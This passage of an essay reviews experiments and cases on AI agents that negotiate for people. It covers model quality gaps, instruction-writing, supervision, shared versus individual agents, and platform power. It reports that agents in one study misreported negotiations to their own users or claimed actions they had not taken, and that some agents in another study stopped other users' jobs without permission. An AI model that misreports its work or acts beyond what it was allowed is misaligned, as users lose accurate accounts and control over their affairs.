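The more immediate worry is that one side will have a better agent. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained over real belongings for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

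Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial for goods with a mean price of about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for one broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The participants mostly didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw the results without being told which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. With only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. A weaker agent's effect is also hard to notice because a finished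 deal doesn't show what a better agent would have obtained.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found a similar gap in simulated haggling over real products, from electronics to houses. Nine models each played both buyer and seller. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, sellers using one of three weaker models earned 9.5% less on average, and buyers using a weaker model paid 1–2% more. The comparison covered only 39 products, with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so property probably influenced the result heavily.

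The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by as much as 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, compared with at most 2.6 points for changing the buyer's model when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If current models behave the same way, a shop would gain more from upgrading its agent than a customer would, which would favour the stronger side in most consumer markets. Workers might benefit from this asymmetry because they sell their labour, but the experiment did not cover wage negotiations.

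Weak models also made mistakes that a person would probably avoid. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases. Some buyer agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. Models have improved greatly since then, so these mistakes should now be rarer, but *Project Deal* used much newer models and still found a gap.

### Writing the instructions

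Two people with the same model can also get different results because they instruct it differently. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for an agent that would haggle over a used Toyota, both as buyer and as seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bonus that depended on the results.

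When people bargained through AI agents, their results were, if anything, more unequal than when they haggled for themselves, even though agents remove differences in nerve and quickness. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and think it could become a new source of inequality. Switching to better models made little difference. Similarly, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a contest of 182,812 AI negotiations in which the strategy in the instructions was one of the main influences on the results.

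In *Project Deal*, by contrast, the results depended on the model and hardly at all on the instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. People in the Toyota experiment wrote the whole strategy themselves, but in *Project Deal* Claude interviewed everyone and turned their answers into instructions, so nobody had to know how to write them. That is the most likely reason the instructions mattered so little. If so, a good interview could remove much of the advantage of machine fluency, and it would be cheaper to provide than a better model for everyone.

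*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two other proposed remedies for unequal agents: a basic agent for everybody, and credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials might work at a flea market, where a buyer can go to the next stall, but a tenant has to deal with her landlord even if he has the better agent. A basic agent would help her more, especially in disputes where competent help is enough.

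### How closely to supervise a delegate

An AI agent that consults its user should learn more about what the user wants. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations, with a language model playing the user. A side earned 13.7% more on average when its user took part than when its agent had only written instructions. A conversation before the negotiation produced about half of the gain, and there was no gain when the user replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you".

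In each of these comparisons, a user took part on only one side, so some of the gain may have come at the other side's expense and might disappear if users took part on both sides. Having time to supervise an agent could then become an advantage, favoring a retired investor over a nurse on night shifts. Sharp and colleagues add that people with fewer alternatives will probably rely on their agents more, so errors and interruptions will hurt them more.

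Users who take part also need to check what their agents tell them. In 14.3% of games, agents misreported the negotiation to their own user, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. For example, an agent might tell its user that the other side offered $52 when it offered $48. This behaviour didn't get users better deals. A written record of every offer that users could read directly would expose most of these false reports.

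People can also lose money by keeping too much control over decisions that an AI could make for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the round, they could let an AI delegate move for them, get advice before a move, or get comments on a move they had planned. Groups with access to a delegate captured about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% in earlier groups without AI. Groups with advice or comments did hardly better than those without AI. Yet participants preferred the adviser, which left the decision to them. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help, so it needs confirming.

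About half of the delegate's advantage went to people in the same groups who weren't using it, because it proposed trades that benefited both sides. Delegates can therefore help people without giving them power over anyone. A user knows best what she wants, so it is useful to consult her about that, but the model may be better at choosing the next offer. This difference helps reconcile the seemingly conflicting results of the two experiments.

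People may treat an AI delegate worse than they would treat the person it represents. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 participants who divided points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen described some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference.

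This could hurt ordinary people if they send agents to bargain with an employer who sends a human negotiator. The penalty would probably shrink if both sides used agents. Average earnings were only about 5% lower in groups where every player was labeled as AI than in groups where every player was labeled as human.

### One agent each or one for everybody

Once everyone has their own agent, the agents have to work with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five recent models in 77 simulated scenarios where several users shared a limited resource. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

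| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the most possible | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everybody in groups of 4 and 8, but not 16 |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the most possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
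| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent carried out one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. The team's agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent could see it only 47–67% of the time because it often checked out before the message arrived.

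With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything about the computing budget fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. This closely resembles the inaction Olson described in large groups, although the agents saved no money by staying idle. GPT and Qwen agents intervened too much, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. This often raised the group's total but would anger the people whose work was lost.

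Most of the remedies were simple. The computing teams did better when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, and the clinic's agents did better with firmer instructions about urgent patients. In group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without changes. So separate agents can work well if someone gives them suitable rules, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces won't always have a leader or rules.

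Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They treat the design of agents as a game and show that everybody can end up worse off when each agent serves its own side, so they recommend mediation. The case for a common agent or mediator is therefore fairly strong when people want roughly compatible things.

The case for a single shared agent is much weaker when its users' interests conflict. The users in *Worse Together* competed for resources but had room for sensible compromises, and the single agent had no owner who preferred one of them. The paper measured success mostly by the group's total, which an agent can sometimes raise by sacrificing one member. If one agent served both a landlord and his tenants, a tenant who told it that she couldn't afford to move would reveal her greatest weakness, and she would have to trust whoever runs the agent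 not to use it against her. If most of a country bargained through the same agent, its operator could tilt millions of deals slightly, and people might not notice, since the participants in *Project Deal* hardly noticed differences of more than 10%.

Each side of a dispute should probably have one agent. Tenants who want the same repairs could share an agent, so that separate agents don't end up waiting for one another to act, and the landlord would use a different one. The tenants should be able to read their agent's instructions, replace it and vote on any final deal, since a shared agent could favour the tenants who set it up. If the two sides want a mediator between their agents, they could choose it jointly and split the cost equally.

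### Stronger users and the platforms between them

Landlords already have something like a shared agent. RealPage's software recommends rents for millions of American flats. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that it combined private data from competing landlords and helped them keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing but agreed in November 2025 to a proposed settlement that would limit its use of recent private data. Olson would have expected landlords to organize before their tenants did. Sharp and colleagues point out that pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, which would be harder to prosecute.

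Laws against price-fixing can restrict people with little bargaining power. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. American employees can bargain through a union, but freelancers whose AI agents agreed on a minimum rate might be breaking the law. A tool that helps them organize could therefore expose them to lawsuits unless legislators extend the union exemption to freelancers.

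Large companies also have more reason to automate negotiation, because they do so much of it. Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers in 2021. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 article in Harvard Business Review, the chatbot reached deals with 64% of the 89 suppliers in a Canadian pilot, which saved Walmart an average of 1.5% and gave it more time to pay. Some small suppliers may have welcomed the chance to negotiate at all, but the suppliers had no comparable agent of their own in the pilot.

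In 2022 the company DoNotPay demonstrated a chatbot that persuaded the internet provider Comcast to take $120 a year off a customer's bill. This is a single success that DoNotPay chose itself, so it is weak evidence of how often the chatbot works. The Federal Trade Commission later acted against the company on a separate matter, for claiming without testing that its "robot lawyer" could match a human lawyer.

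AI agents also depend on the platforms where they do business. *The Coasean Singularity*, a paper on markets with AI agents, says much depends on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. A store has little reason to supply a shopping agent that sends users to a cheaper rival, whereas an independent agent could compare all the stores. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* goes further and says independent agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users.

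Platforms have a reason to resist agents that act for their customers. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for users, complaining that the agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon has a fair point about identification, because stores need to be able to block fraud. But if identifying an agent also lets a store exclude it, the store decides whether its customers may use an agent at all. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves and large platforms to admit the honest ones would address both problems.
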